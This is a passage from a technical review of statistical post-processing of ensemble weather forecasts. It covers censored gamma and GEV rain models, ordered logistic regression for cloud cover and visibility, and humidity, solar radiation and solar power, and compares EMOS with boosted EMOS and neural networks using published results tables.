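Researchers still use the censored GEV model as a baseline, for example in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026).

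### The censored shifted gamma model

A gamma distribution becomes less skewed as the expected amount grows, and rain does the same. Its shape $k$ and scale $\theta$ follow from its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$k=\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad \theta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The skewness is $2/\sqrt k=2\sigma/\mu$. If the variance grows in proportion to the mean, the skewness falls as $1/\sqrt\mu$, so a forecast of heavy rain is more symmetric than a forecast of drizzle. However, a gamma distribution has no probability below zero to censor. The model therefore shifts it down by an amount $\delta>0$ first:

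$$\tilde F(y)=F_k\!\left(\frac{y+\delta}{\theta}\right)\quad\text{for } y\ge 0,$$

where $F_k$ is the cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale 1. The chance of no rain is $F_k(\delta/\theta)$.

Baran and Nemoda's version is the simpler one:

$$\mu=a_0+a_1x_1+\dots+a_mx_m,\qquad \sigma^2=b_0+b_1\bar x,$$

with one fitted $\delta$ for all forecasts and a shared weight for members that are interchangeable.

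Scheuerer and Hamill's version takes three steps:

1. Replace each member's forecast with the observed amount of the same rank in the local record. If 8 mm is the 90th percentile of past forecasts and 12 mm is the 90th percentile of past observations, a forecast of 8 mm becomes 12 mm. This is called quantile mapping.
2. Fit a censored shifted gamma distribution to all past observations for the place and season. Its parameters are $\mu_{cl}$, $\sigma_{cl}$ and $\delta_{cl}$.
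3. Let the ensemble move the forecast away from this climatological distribution:

$$\mu=\frac{\mu_{cl}}{\alpha_1}\ln\!\left[1+(e^{\alpha_1}-1)\left(\alpha_2+\alpha_3\,\mathrm{POP}+\alpha_4\frac{\bar x}{\bar x_{cl}}+\alpha_5\frac{\bar w}{\bar w_{cl}}\right)\right],$$

$$\sigma=\alpha_6\,\sigma_{cl}\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_{cl}}\right)^{\alpha_7}+\alpha_8\,\mathrm{MD},\qquad \delta=\delta_{cl}.$$

POP is the share of forecasts with rain, $\bar w$ is the forecast amount of water vapour in the air column, and the subscript $cl$ marks long-term averages. All ensemble statistics use forecasts from a neighbourhood around the location, as in Scheuerer's earlier model. MD here also includes differences between grid points.

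The logarithm reduces forecasts of heavy rain, which are especially unreliable at long range. When $\alpha_1$ is near zero, $\mu$ is a linear function of the predictors. With $\alpha_1=0.5$, $\alpha_4=1$ and the other terms at zero, a forecast of four times the usual rainfall gives a mean of only 2.6 times the climatological mean. If the ensemble has no skill, fitting can give $\alpha_2=\alpha_6=1$ and zero coefficients for the predictors, which makes the forecast the climatological distribution.

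Scheuerer and Hamill tested the model on 12-hour rainfall over the contiguous United States from 2002 to 2013, with a separate fit for each grid point and month. A basic version with three coefficients did well. The refinements together raised the CRPS skill relative to climatology by only 0.01 to 0.015, and most of that came from the logarithm. Choosing a good neighbourhood size brought a similar or larger gain, and the best radius for forecasts four to five days ahead was more than 300 km.

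Fresh snow can be handled in the same way, since on many days none falls. Météo-France forecasts its depth by running a snowpack model on a 35-member ensemble, and the results are biased and underdispersed. Researchers have corrected them with a censored shifted gamma regression fitted to manual depth measurements in the French Alps and Pyrenees. Fitting to measured depths has an advantage over calibrating the precipitation forecast first, which would still leave the depth uncertain because 10 mm of water can make 5 cm of wet snow or well over 10 cm of powder.

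### Comparing the two censored models

The two distributions can be almost identical except in the far tail. A censored GEV distribution with shape 0.2, the same mean before censoring as in the worked example and the same 22% chance of no rain gives a 6.2% chance of more than 10 mm, compared with 6.4% for the shifted gamma. For more than 20 mm, the GEV gives 0.9% and the shifted gamma 0.5%. For more than 50 mm, the GEV gives 0.03%, about 100 times the shifted gamma's 0.0003%.

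Baran and Nemoda compared the models on 24-hour rainfall, using 20,522 cases from the Pacific Northwest in 2008 and 1,180 from Hungary in one winter half-year. They also included Bayesian model averaging, which gives each ensemble member its own chance of no rain and its own gamma curve for the cube root of the amount.

| Forecast | Pacific Northwest, CRPS | Interval width | Hungary, CRPS | Interval width |
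|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 2.929 mm | 8.60 mm | 0.485 mm | 2.44 mm |
| Shifted gamma | 2.252 mm | 8.35 mm | 0.465 mm | 2.19 mm |
| Censored GEV | 2.283 mm | 8.68 mm | 0.477 mm | 2.19 mm |
| Bayesian model averaging | 2.357 mm | 9.52 mm | 0.532 mm | 2.85 mm |

The intervals should contain 77.8% of the observations in the Pacific Northwest and 83.3% in Hungary. The shifted gamma had a significantly better CRPS than the GEV in both regions, by 1.4% and 2.5%, but the GEV was better at predicting whether it would rain at all and had PIT values closer to uniform.

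Baran and Lerch tried to combine the two distributions in a mixture, as they had done for wind, estimating all the coefficients in one search. The search worked poorly, probably because the score does not change smoothly with the coefficients, and they abandoned that version.

### Transformations and logistic regression

An older way to handle skewed data is to transform them until they look normal. Square or cube roots pull in the upper tail and make the errors of heavy and light forecasts more alike, so a simpler formula for the variance is enough. This can help if the training record is short.

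However, taking roots distorts the ensemble's spread. Scheuerer and Hamill give an example with two ensembles that both have a mean of 3 mm. One forecasts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 10 mm, and the other 0, 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 5 mm. The average difference between two members is 4.0 mm in the first and 2.3 mm in the second. After a cube-root transformation, these averages become 0.595 and 0.730, so the second ensemble looks more uncertain. The cube root shrinks the gap between the 10 mm forecast and the others, and exaggerates the difference between no rain and a little.

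A meta-Gaussian model transforms both forecasts and observations to a standard normal distribution by matching percentiles, then joins them through a Gaussian copula. *Relative Skills of Two PQPF Mechanisms for Postprocessing Medium-Term Precipitation Forecast* (Zhang, Scheuerer and colleagues, 2018) compares a version of this model with the shifted gamma model. If the transformed forecast is $u$ and its correlation with the transformed observation is $\rho$, then given the forecast, the transformed observation has a normal distribution with mean $\rho u$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. Transforming this distribution back gives the rain forecast. With $\rho=0.7$, a forecast at its own 95th percentile implies a 24% chance that the observation will exceed its 95th percentile, compared with 5% without a forecast. The meta-Gaussian model uses only the ensemble mean, so the ensemble spread has no effect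 on the result.

Logistic regression predicts the probability of staying at or below a threshold, such as 5 mm, directly from the ensemble. Extended logistic regression keeps the probabilities for different thresholds consistent by making the threshold $q$ itself a predictor:

$$P(Y\le q)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(b_2\sqrt q-b_0-b_1x)\big)},$$

with $x$ a statistic such as a root of the ensemble mean. This formula is equivalent to saying that $\sqrt Y$ has a logistic distribution with location $(b_0+b_1x)/b_2$ and scale $1/b_2$, censored at zero. With a location of 1 and a scale of 0.8, the chance of no rain is 22% and the chance of more than 20 mm is 1.3%.

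Extended logistic regression is therefore close to EMOS. The main difference is that it is fitted using only which thresholds each observation exceeded. Censored logistic regression fits the same kind of distribution to the exact amounts and can let the scale depend on the ensemble's spread. Jordan and colleagues fitted censored regressions of this family to 4,971 rainfall forecasts with 11 members, and all of them improved substantially on the raw ensemble.

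Scheuerer's German test compared three of these methods. The table shows their skill relative to the raw ensemble:

| Method | CRPS | Any rain | Over 5 mm | Over 10 mm | Over 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended logistic regression | 0.052 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Censored GEV | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 |

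The difference in CRPS between EMOS and logistic regression was far from significant. Neighbourhood predictors improved EMOS by much more than this difference.

### Heavy rain

A distribution with few parameters should help most with heavy rain, because it can extrapolate from light and moderate rain. At 1,075 of 1,136 German gauges, more than 15 mm fell in the six-hour period on fewer than 1% of the days in 2011. Scheuerer's forecasts for that threshold were still reliable after training on only 30 days at a time. He left open whether this holds for more extreme amounts, which would take a much larger data set to test.

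Scheuerer and Hamill compared their shifted gamma model with an analog method, which searches the record for past forecasts similar to the current one and uses the observations that followed. The gamma model scored better at thresholds of 1, 10 and 25 mm in 12 hours. Both methods were reliable, but the gamma model more often issued high probabilities of heavy rain. For a storm in Washington State in November 2006, it kept most of the raw ensemble's strong signal, while the analog method gave only moderate probabilities.

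This advantage depended on a long record. The full model was trained on 91 days from each of 11 years. When Scheuerer and Hamill cut this to a single year, the Brier skill score for amounts above 25 mm fell by up to 0.1 for first-day forecasts, and the forecasts became overconfident. Adding data from 19 similar places gave 1,820 cases, almost twice as many as in the 11 years, but the forecasts were still worse than those trained on the full record. The 20 places mostly share the same storms in a single year, so their data include fewer different storms than 11 years of data do.

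Szabó and colleagues trained the shifted gamma model on only 30 days of ECMWF forecasts, sorting the grid points into 8,000 clusters so that each fit had about 1,360 cases. At every lead time from one to ten days, its results did not differ significantly from those of quantile mapping that used 20 years of data. But they tested thresholds only up to 10 mm in 24 hours, over 52 summer days, so a short record may be enough for ordinary rain but not for the amounts that cause floods.

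Correction can also fail to improve on the raw ensemble. In the European test, EMOS had a significantly better CRPS than the raw high-resolution ensemble at lead times of one, three, seven and ten days, but not five. In Hungary, where the raw ensemble was already well calibrated, the shifted gamma model was slightly worse than no correction for more than 5 mm of rain (Brier skill −0.011) and more than 7 mm (−0.025), then slightly better again at 9 mm. Only 394 of the Hungarian cases had any rain, which is too few to tell such small differences from chance.

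### Northern tropical Africa

A forecast can improve greatly on the raw ensemble and still not be useful. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, compared nine global ensembles over northern tropical Africa in the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014 with a climatological forecast that used no weather model. For each station and date, the climatological forecast consisted of the 150 rainfall values observed within two days of that date in the previous 30 years.

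The table shows the average CRPS in millimetres for ECMWF's forecasts at 132 rain gauges:

| Forecast | West Sahel, 1 day | East Sahel, 1 day | Guinea Coast, 1 day | West Sahel, 5 days | East Sahel, 5 days | Guinea Coast, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.50 | 2.63 | 6.99 | 12.80 | 8.42 | 19.69 |
| Climatology | 3.75 | 2.08 | 5.28 | 11.63 | 7.07 | 16.54 |
| Censored GEV | 3.75 | 2.15 | 5.25 | 11.62 | 7.34 | 16.44 |
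| Bayesian model averaging | 3.71 | 2.07 | 5.20 | 11.47 | 6.94 | 16.33 |

The columns give rainfall totals over one day and over five days. EMOS lowered the CRPS of the one-day forecasts by 17 to 25%, but the corrected forecasts only matched climatology in the West Sahel, were slightly better on the Guinea Coast and were worse in the East Sahel. The raw ensemble was much too wet. On the Guinea Coast in 2014, about 56% of the observations were below the lowest member. EMOS removed this error, but the corrected forecasts hardly ever gave a chance of rain above 70%, because the ensemble contained little information about which days would be wet.

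The comparison somewhat disadvantages EMOS. Vogel and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients per region to the previous 20 days, so EMOS could not use each station's own climate, whereas the climatological forecast used 30 years of it. But separate fits for each station with longer training periods gave very similar results, so the training data are unlikely to explain the lack of skill.

The ensembles did contain some information about rain over larger areas. Measured against satellite estimates, Bayesian model averaging had a CRPS about 4% lower than climatology's for boxes a quarter of a degree wide, and 6 to 11% lower for boxes of 5 by 2 degrees. Combining seven of the ensembles improved the forecasts only slightly more.

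Vogel and colleagues suspect the cause is how global models represent thunderstorms. Much of the region's rain comes from large, organised storm systems, which the models approximated with simplified formulas because their grids were too coarse to simulate them directly. The storms also affect the wider monsoon circulation, so errors in representing them can make forecasts of five-day totals worse too.

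## Cloud cover, humidity, visibility and solar radiation

Cloud cover, relative humidity, visibility and solar radiation have both a lower and an upper limit, while rain has only a lower limit, at zero. Cloud cover ranges from none of the sky to all of it, and relative humidity from 0 to 100%. Weather stations report visibility only up to a maximum such as 70 km, and sunlight at the ground lies between zero and roughly what a cloudless sky lets through. Many observations fall exactly on a limit, so a forecast has to give the limits some probability of their own, as a rain forecast does for a dry day. Most stations also report cloud cover and visibility in steps.

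A mean and a variance describe such variables badly. Suppose low cloud will either form or not, so half the members forecast a clear sky and half an overcast one. The mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's cloud fraction are then both 0.5. A normal distribution with these values gives a 38% chance that clouds cover between a quarter and three quarters of the sky, which no member forecasts. Censoring the distribution at 0 and 1 gives a 16% chance each to clear and overcast skies but leaves 68% for everything in between. Truncating it there instead raises the 38% to 56%.

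A much wider normal distribution would suit this day. With a standard deviation of 2, censoring puts 40% of the probability on each limit. But EMOS uses the same link function every day, and to produce this width it would have to multiply the ensemble variance by 16. On a day when the members agree on a half-covered sky, with an ensemble standard deviation of 0.1, the same factor would give a 21% chance that the sky is completely clear or completely overcast.

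Models for these variables often use the share of ensemble members at a limit as an extra predictor because, as with rain, it adds information that the mean and variance lack.

### Cloud cover

Stations usually report cloud cover in eighths of the sky, called oktas, so an observation can take only nine values. The steps are uneven because observers have to report one eighth if there is any cloud, even if it covers only 1% of the sky, and seven eighths if there is any gap in an otherwise overcast sky.

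Weather models forecast cloud cover less well than temperature or wind. Hemri, Haiden and Pappenberger (2016), in *Discrete Postprocessing of Total Cloud Cover Ensemble Forecasts*, note that in 2004 ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts for Europe beat a persistence forecast, which assumes that the current cloud cover won't change, only up to the third day. Part of the error comes from the observations. A human observer sees clouds over an area 10 to 100 km across, while an automatic instrument measures only what passes directly overhead, and neither area necessarily matches a model grid cell.

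Because there are only nine possible values, Hemri and colleagues forecast a probability for each value instead of a continuous distribution. They compared two kinds of logistic regression. Multinomial logistic regression gives each category its own coefficients:

$$P(Y=y_k)=\frac{e^{L_k}}{1+\sum_{l=1}^{8}e^{L_l}},\qquad L_k=\beta_{0k}+\mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\beta_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,8.$$

The ninth category gets the remaining probability. The predictors $\mathbf{x}$ are the mean of the 50 perturbed members, the control run, the high-resolution run, the ensemble variance, the share of members that forecast a clear sky and the share that forecast an overcast sky. With these six predictors, the model has 56 coefficients.

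Ordered logistic regression, also called proportional odds logistic regression, makes use of the order of the categories:

$$P(Y\le y_k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\alpha_k+\mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\gamma)\big)},\qquad \alpha_1<\alpha_2<\dots<\alpha_8.$$

Each category except the last has its own threshold $\alpha_k$, but all share the weights $\boldsymbol\gamma$. Hemri and colleagues added a seventh predictor, which pulls forecasts of a nearly clear or nearly overcast sky towards partial cloud cover when the ensemble members differ. The model still has only 15 coefficients.

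A given change in the predictors multiplies the odds of cloud cover at or below each category by the same factor. If the chance of at most two eighths is 20% and the chance of at most six eighths is 60%, a change that doubles the odds raises these chances to 33% and 75%.

The thresholds let the model put a lot of probability on both limits. If $\mathbf{x}^\top\boldsymbol\gamma$ is zero, $\alpha_1=-0.4$ and $\alpha_8=0.4$, the forecast probabilities are 40% for clear, 40% for overcast and 20% for anything in between. However, the predictors can only shift this distribution towards clearer or cloudier skies. A day when all members forecast a half-covered sky can get the same forecast as a day when they split evenly between clear and overcast. Multinomial regression can give the two days different forecasts, but it has almost four times as many coefficients to estimate.

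Hemri and colleagues tested both models on ECMWF forecasts up to ten days ahead for 3,330 stations around the world, from 2007 to early 2014, fitting each station separately on the previous five years. The raw ensemble had a better CRPS than climatology at one, three and six days, but not at ten. Both models beat the raw ensemble and climatology at every lead time, on both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. Ordered regression was slightly better than multinomial regression, so the multinomial model's extra flexibility did not improve the forecasts. Fitting the summer and winter halves of the year separately helped slightly.

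Correction usually makes forecasts wider, and it did so for these cloud cover forecasts three days ahead. At six and ten days, however, the corrected forecasts were sharper and better calibrated than the raw ensemble. The main reason is that the raw ensemble gave too much probability to completely clear and completely overcast skies. In Brussels, for example, the most common observation was seven eighths, but the ensemble favoured eight. Part of this mismatch could come from observers being reluctant to report the two extremes, although Hemri and colleagues found no systematic difference between stations with human observers and automatic ones.

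Baran, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction*, tested three machine-learning classifiers on the same data. With the same predictors, seasonally fitted ordered regression had the best CRPS up to day seven, and a small neural network was best after that. Random forests, which average many decision trees, improved least on the raw ensemble. The PIT histograms of ordered regression and the neural network were almost perfectly flat. When the ensemble's mean rainfall forecast was added as a predictor, the neural network was significantly better than ordered regression from about day four. Ordered regression is thus enough to calibrate cloud cover, and more flexible methods help mainly by making better use of additional predictors.

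Ordinary EMOS is an option when observations are continuous. Hemri (2020) applied it to hourly cloud cover forecasts from the Swiss COSMO-E ensemble, using satellite data as the observations. Including other weather variables, such as the pressure difference between Basel and Lugano, improved the forecasts of low cloud and fog in winter.

### Relative humidity

Relative humidity is usually continuous and rarely comes near zero, so the upper limit causes most of the difficulty. The simplest adaptation of EMOS keeps the normal distribution and either truncates or censors it at both ends. Truncation gives, for $0\le x\le100$,

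$$F(x)=\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{100-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu}{\sigma}\right)},$$

while censoring gives

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}0, & x<0,\\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right), & 0\le x<100,\\ 1, & x\ge100.\end{cases}$$

For a damp night with a location of 95% and a scale of 8%, the normal distribution puts 27% of its probability above 100%. Censoring turns this into a 27% chance of exactly 100%, and truncation spreads it over the lower values. The table shows how much the choice matters for a fog forecast:

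| Quantity | Censored | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly 100% | 27% | 0% |
| Chance of more than 98% | 35% | 12% |
| Mean | 93.7% | 91.4% |

In dry air, the choice makes no practical difference, because with a location of 30% and the same scale, zero is almost four standard deviations below the location.

Censoring suits a station that often reports exactly 100%, and truncation one whose readings approach 100% without accumulating there. The CRPS of the censored version follows directly from that of the normal distribution $F_{\mathcal N}$. For any observation between the limits,

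$$\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y)=\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\mathcal N},y)-\int_{-\infty}^{0}F_{\mathcal N}(z)^2\,dz-\int_{100}^{\infty}\big(1-F_{\mathcal N}(z)\big)^2\,dz.$$

The integrals have closed forms, so fitting is still fast. In the example, censoring improves the score by 0.2 percentage points whatever the observation.

Humidity rarely clusters at both of its limits as cloud cover does, so a censored or truncated normal distribution should usually calibrate its forecasts. The distribution is most likely to fail near saturation, when fog may or may not form. A PIT histogram for damp nights alone would show this failure more clearly than one for the whole year.

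### Visibility

Visibility is the greatest distance at which a person can see a dark object against the sky at the horizon. Automatic sensors measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Most weather models derive visibility from quantities such as humidity and rain rather than simulating it directly. ECMWF has included visibility in its ensemble since 2015 but advises users in its guide to keep their expectations low. Hurst and Evans (2025), of the UK's Met Office, point out that it is hard to add skill by post-processing forecasts this poor.

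Stations usually report visibility in steps of 100 m up to 5 km, then 1 km up to 30 km, then 5 km up to 70 km, which gives 84 possible values. Baran and Lakatos (2023), in *Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts*, treated these as categories, as Hemri and colleagues had done for cloud cover. With eight predictors, multinomial regression would need 747 coefficients, so they used ordered regression, which needs about 90. *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing of Ensemble Weather* (2025) still uses ordered regression as its benchmark for visibility.

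Baran and Baran (2024), in *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts*, went back to a continuous distribution. Some stations report visibility in steps of 10 m, which is fine enough to treat as continuous. A histogram of these observations has one group of very low values, a second hump at medium to high visibility, and a pile at the maximum. No distribution with a single peak fits this, so the model mixes two:

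$$p(x)=(1-\omega)\,g_c(x)+\omega\,h_c(x),\qquad \omega=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma\,\bar f)}.$$

Here $g_c$ is a gamma distribution and $h_c$ a normal distribution truncated at zero, both censored at the highest reported visibility, and $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean. As in EMOS, the centre of each distribution is a linear function of the ensemble forecasts, and its width is a function of the ensemble's spread. Sine and cosine terms let the centres change with the season. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 per kilometre, the truncated normal gets a weight of 62% when the ensemble mean is 5 km and 95% when it is 30 km. The formula for this weight has no constant term, so for a positive $\gamma$ the weight never falls below half, even when the ensemble predicts dense fog.

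The model has 15 coefficients, or 17 if a high-resolution run is available. Baran and Baran fitted them by minimising the logarithmic score, since the CRPS has no simple closed form for this mixture. They used ECMWF forecasts for stations in central Europe in 2021 and western Europe in 2018, both subsets of the stations that Baran and Lakatos used.

The table gives the average CRPS as a percentage of the raw ensemble's. Climatology here means the observations of the previous 30 to 52 days, used as an ensemble.

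| Study | Forecast | 2021 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran and Lakatos (30 and 42 stations) | Ordered regression, local | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| | Neural network, best version | 70.7% | 65.5% |
| | Climatology | 75.6% | 68.2% |
| Baran and Baran (13 and 32 stations) | Mixture, local | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| | Mixture, clustered | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| | Bayesian model averaging | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| | Climatology | 79.3% | 67.3% |

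Every method beat the raw ensemble by a wide margin, but climatology did too, so the raw ensemble is a weak reference. Relative to climatology, the best ordered regression lowered the CRPS by 10% in 2021 and 5% in 2018, and the best mixture lowered it by 7% in 2021 and 3% in 2018. These results slightly favour ordered regression, but the two studies used different stations and climatologies, and neither tested both methods on the same data. The mixture has the advantage of giving probabilities for any range, such as 120 to 180 m, and a user can convert its forecast into the 84 categories.

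Neither method was perfectly calibrated. In 2021, the raw ensemble's 90% intervals contained 28% to 66% of the observations, depending on the lead time. The intervals from local ordered regression missed the 90% target by 2.5 percentage points on average, usually because they contained too many observations. A statistical test still rejected the hypothesis that its PIT values were uniform at all 40 lead times. The mixture did not fully remove the raw forecasts' bias in 2021, and its 96% intervals missed their target by more than 3 points. In 2018, the clustered version missed by only 0.7 points.

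Low visibility, which matters most to pilots and drivers, was the hardest to forecast. For visibility of at most 1 km, the mixture did no better than climatology in either data set, and in 2021 it beat the raw ensemble only at short lead times. For the 10 km threshold in 2021, it beat climatology up to 204 hours ahead. Poor inputs may be a larger obstacle than the shape of the distribution. Baran and Baran suggested adding visibility forecasts from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service as a predictor, and doing so later brought a significant further improvement.

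A single-peaked distribution is unsuitable for visibility. A mixture or a category model removes most of the miscalibration, and the category model assumes no shape for the distribution of visibility.

### Solar radiation

The usual measure of solar radiation at the ground is global horizontal irradiance, the power of sunlight on a level surface, in watts per square metre (W/m²). It is always zero at night and therefore trivial to forecast, so including those hours in an average score would make any method look better. The lower limit matters around sunrise and sunset, when the observed value may or may not be exactly zero.

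The upper limit is approximately the irradiance under a cloudless sky, which changes with the height of the sun. An irradiance of 300 W/m² might occur in bright sunshine at noon in December or under thick cloud at noon in June. Dividing the irradiance by its cloudless value gives the clear-sky index, which makes different hours and seasons easier to compare.

EMOS models for irradiance mostly deal with the lower limit, in the same way as for rain. In *A two-step machine learning approach to statistical post-processing of weather forecasts*, Baran and Baran describe the version that Schulz and colleagues proposed in 2021. It censors a logistic distribution at zero, so the chance of no sunlight is

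$$P(Y=0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\mu/\sigma}}.$$

The link functions are

$$\mu=\gamma_0+\gamma_1f_{\text{ctrl}}+\gamma_2\bar f+\nu p_0,\qquad \sigma=\exp\!\big(\delta_0+\delta_1\log S^2\big),$$

with $f_{\text{ctrl}}$ the control run, $\bar f$ the mean of the other members, $S^2$ the ensemble variance and $p_0$ the share of members that forecast zero. At night all members are zero, so the logarithm of the variance is undefined and the model cannot be used.

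Shortly before sunset, a censored logistic distribution with a location of 20 W/m² and a scale of 15 W/m² gives a 21% chance of zero irradiance. A censored normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation before censoring gives 23%. Baran and Baran found that the two versions performed almost equally well on half-hourly forecasts from an 11-member ensemble for Hungary. They used the normal version for neural networks because training with the logistic version was much less stable.

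Censoring at zero does nothing about the upper limit. If irradiance under a cloudless sky would be 800 W/m² and the forecast has a location of 780 and a scale of 40, the logistic distribution gives a 38% chance of exceeding 800. Light reflected from the edges of clouds can briefly push irradiance above the cloudless value, but far less often than that. Censoring at the cloudless value as well would prevent forecasts above it, though the forecaster would have to calculate the limit for every place and time.

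### Solar power

A solar plant's output has a fixed upper limit, because its inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, cannot deliver more than their rated power. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2025) studied seven Hungarian plants in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*. At one of them, Bodajk, the panels have a nominal power of 590 kW but the inverters deliver at most 498 kW, so on a sunny day the output can be exactly 498 kW.

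The study converted each of ECMWF's 51 members into a power forecast with a physical model of the plant. The model calculates, among other things, the sunlight on the tilted panels, shading between rows, cell temperature and inverter losses. The forecasts were for the next day in 15-minute steps. The data cover 2019 to 2023, with about 17,000 daytime values a year at each plant.

Mayer and colleagues compared seven ways of correcting the power forecasts:

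- **With a fixed distribution:** EMOS, a version of EMOS that selects from additional predictors, and a neural network that sets the parameters of the distribution. Power is expressed as a share of the plant's capacity, and the EMOS and neural-network models use a normal distribution censored at 0 and 1.
- **Without a fixed distribution:** linear quantile regression, which estimates chosen percentiles directly, and three neural networks that do the same with nonlinear functions.

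All seven methods significantly improved on the raw ensemble. Methods that did not assume a fixed distribution beat those that did, and the nonlinear quantile methods were best. Machine-learning methods also did better than their traditional counterparts, so dropping the assumed distribution and allowing nonlinear relationships each helped.

A likely reason is that power errors are lopsided. If the forecast is 90% of capacity, output can be at most 10 percentage points above it, but an unexpected cloud bank can leave output 60 points below. Censoring moves the probability above the upper limit onto the limit itself, without lengthening the lower tail. The lower limit may also have slightly disadvantaged the fixed distribution. Mayer and colleagues removed daytime values of exactly zero, which indicate faults or maintenance, but a censored normal distribution still gives zero some probability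 when expected output is low.

The censored normal is a reasonable choice for forecasting solar power if the plant has only a short record, since it has few coefficients to estimate. With several years of data, a method that does not assume a distribution is better.

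## Machine-learning post-processors compared with EMOS

Neural networks beat EMOS in the Hungarian solar-power study. Anyone who proposes a new correction method now usually has to show that it improves on EMOS.

EMOS became the standard baseline partly because it is easy to use. It has few coefficients, its CRPS usually has a closed formula, and free R packages such as crch and scoringRules supply the code. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) fitted a separate EMOS model for every combination of 175 German stations, 12 months and 22 lead times. All 46,200 fits took 19 minutes. They note that Bayesian model averaging tends to perform about as well but is more complicated.

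In preliminary work for their study of ECMWF forecasts, Richardson and colleagues tried several calibration methods on temperature, rain, wind and cloud cover, and EMOS gave the best results for all four. At European stations, the corrected temperature forecast for day 6 had about the same CRPS as the raw forecast for day 4. Correction also gained about two days for cloud cover, more than two for wind and at least one for rain. ECMWF typically needs a decade of model development and better data to gain one day.

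Neural networks came later. Rasp and Lerch believed that their 2018 study was the first to use them for correcting ensemble forecasts.

### Boosted EMOS

Standard EMOS uses only forecasts of the variable it corrects. The weather model also forecasts other variables, such as cloud, humidity and soil moisture, that help predict the error. For example, a temperature forecast may be too warm mainly on clear nights. But a regression with dozens of predictors fits noise in the training data.

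In 2017, Messner and colleagues proposed boosting as a remedy. Their version of EMOS makes the location and the logarithm of the scale linear functions of all $p$ available predictors:

$$\mu=a+\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_ix_i,\qquad \sigma=\exp\Big(c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}d_ix_i\Big).$$

The algorithm then builds up the coefficients gradually:

1. Set all coefficients to zero.
2. For each training case, calculate how the score would change with a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$.
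3. Find the predictor that correlates most strongly with these slopes.
4. Move the coefficient of that predictor a small step in the direction that improves the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop before the fit converges.

Predictors that the algorithm has not picked by then keep a coefficient of zero. Boosted EMOS is still a linear regression with a fixed distribution, and it differs from ordinary EMOS mainly in how many predictors it uses.

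### Distributional regression networks

Rasp and Lerch kept the normal distribution of EMOS and replaced the link functions with a neural network, an approach now known as a distributional regression network. It works as follows:

1. Collect the predictors for one forecast in a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$.
2. In a hidden layer, calculate many nodes of the form $h_j=\max(0,\;\mathbf{w}_j^\top\mathbf{x}+b_j)$, each with its own weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and constant $b_j$.
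3. Form two weighted sums of the nodes. One is the mean $\mu$ and the other the standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. Calculate the CRPS of the resulting normal distribution with the closed formula, and adjust all the weights to lower the average over the training data.
5. Train ten such networks from different random starting weights, and average their values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Without the hidden layer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are linear functions of the predictors, and the network is nearly the same as EMOS. The hidden layer lets the effect of one predictor depend on another. Suppose a weather model is 3 °C too warm on clear, calm nights and correct on all others. With $c$ the cloud fraction and $w$ the wind speed in m/s, the node $\max(0,\,1-c-w/4)$ is 1 on a clear, calm night and 0 when the sky is overcast or the wind reaches 4 m/s. A weight of −3 on this node removes the error. A linear formula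 has to give cloud the same effect in any wind. If the four combinations of clear or cloudy and calm or windy are equally common, the best linear correction is −2.25 °C on clear, calm nights, −0.75 °C when only one of the two conditions holds, and +0.75 °C on cloudy, windy nights.

Rasp and Lerch used one network for all stations. To distinguish the stations, they gave each one two extra numbers, called a station embedding, which the network learns along with its weights. Stations with similar errors can end up with similar numbers, even if they are far apart.

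### The German temperature test

Rasp and Lerch corrected ECMWF's temperature forecasts for 48 hours ahead at German weather stations. They trained every method either on 2015 alone or on 2007–2015, and tested it on about 182,000 forecasts from 2016. The extra predictors were the means and standard deviations of 17 other forecast variables. The networks also received the position and altitude of the station and the height of the model's terrain there. The table gives the average CRPS in °C:

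| Method | Predictors | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Global EMOS | Temperature | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Local EMOS | Temperature | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Local boosted EMOS | All | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Local quantile regression forest | All | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Network without hidden layer | Temperature, embedding | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Network without hidden layer | All, embedding | 0.88 | 0.87 |
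| Network with hidden layer | All, no embedding | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Network with hidden layer | All, embedding | 0.82 | 0.78 |

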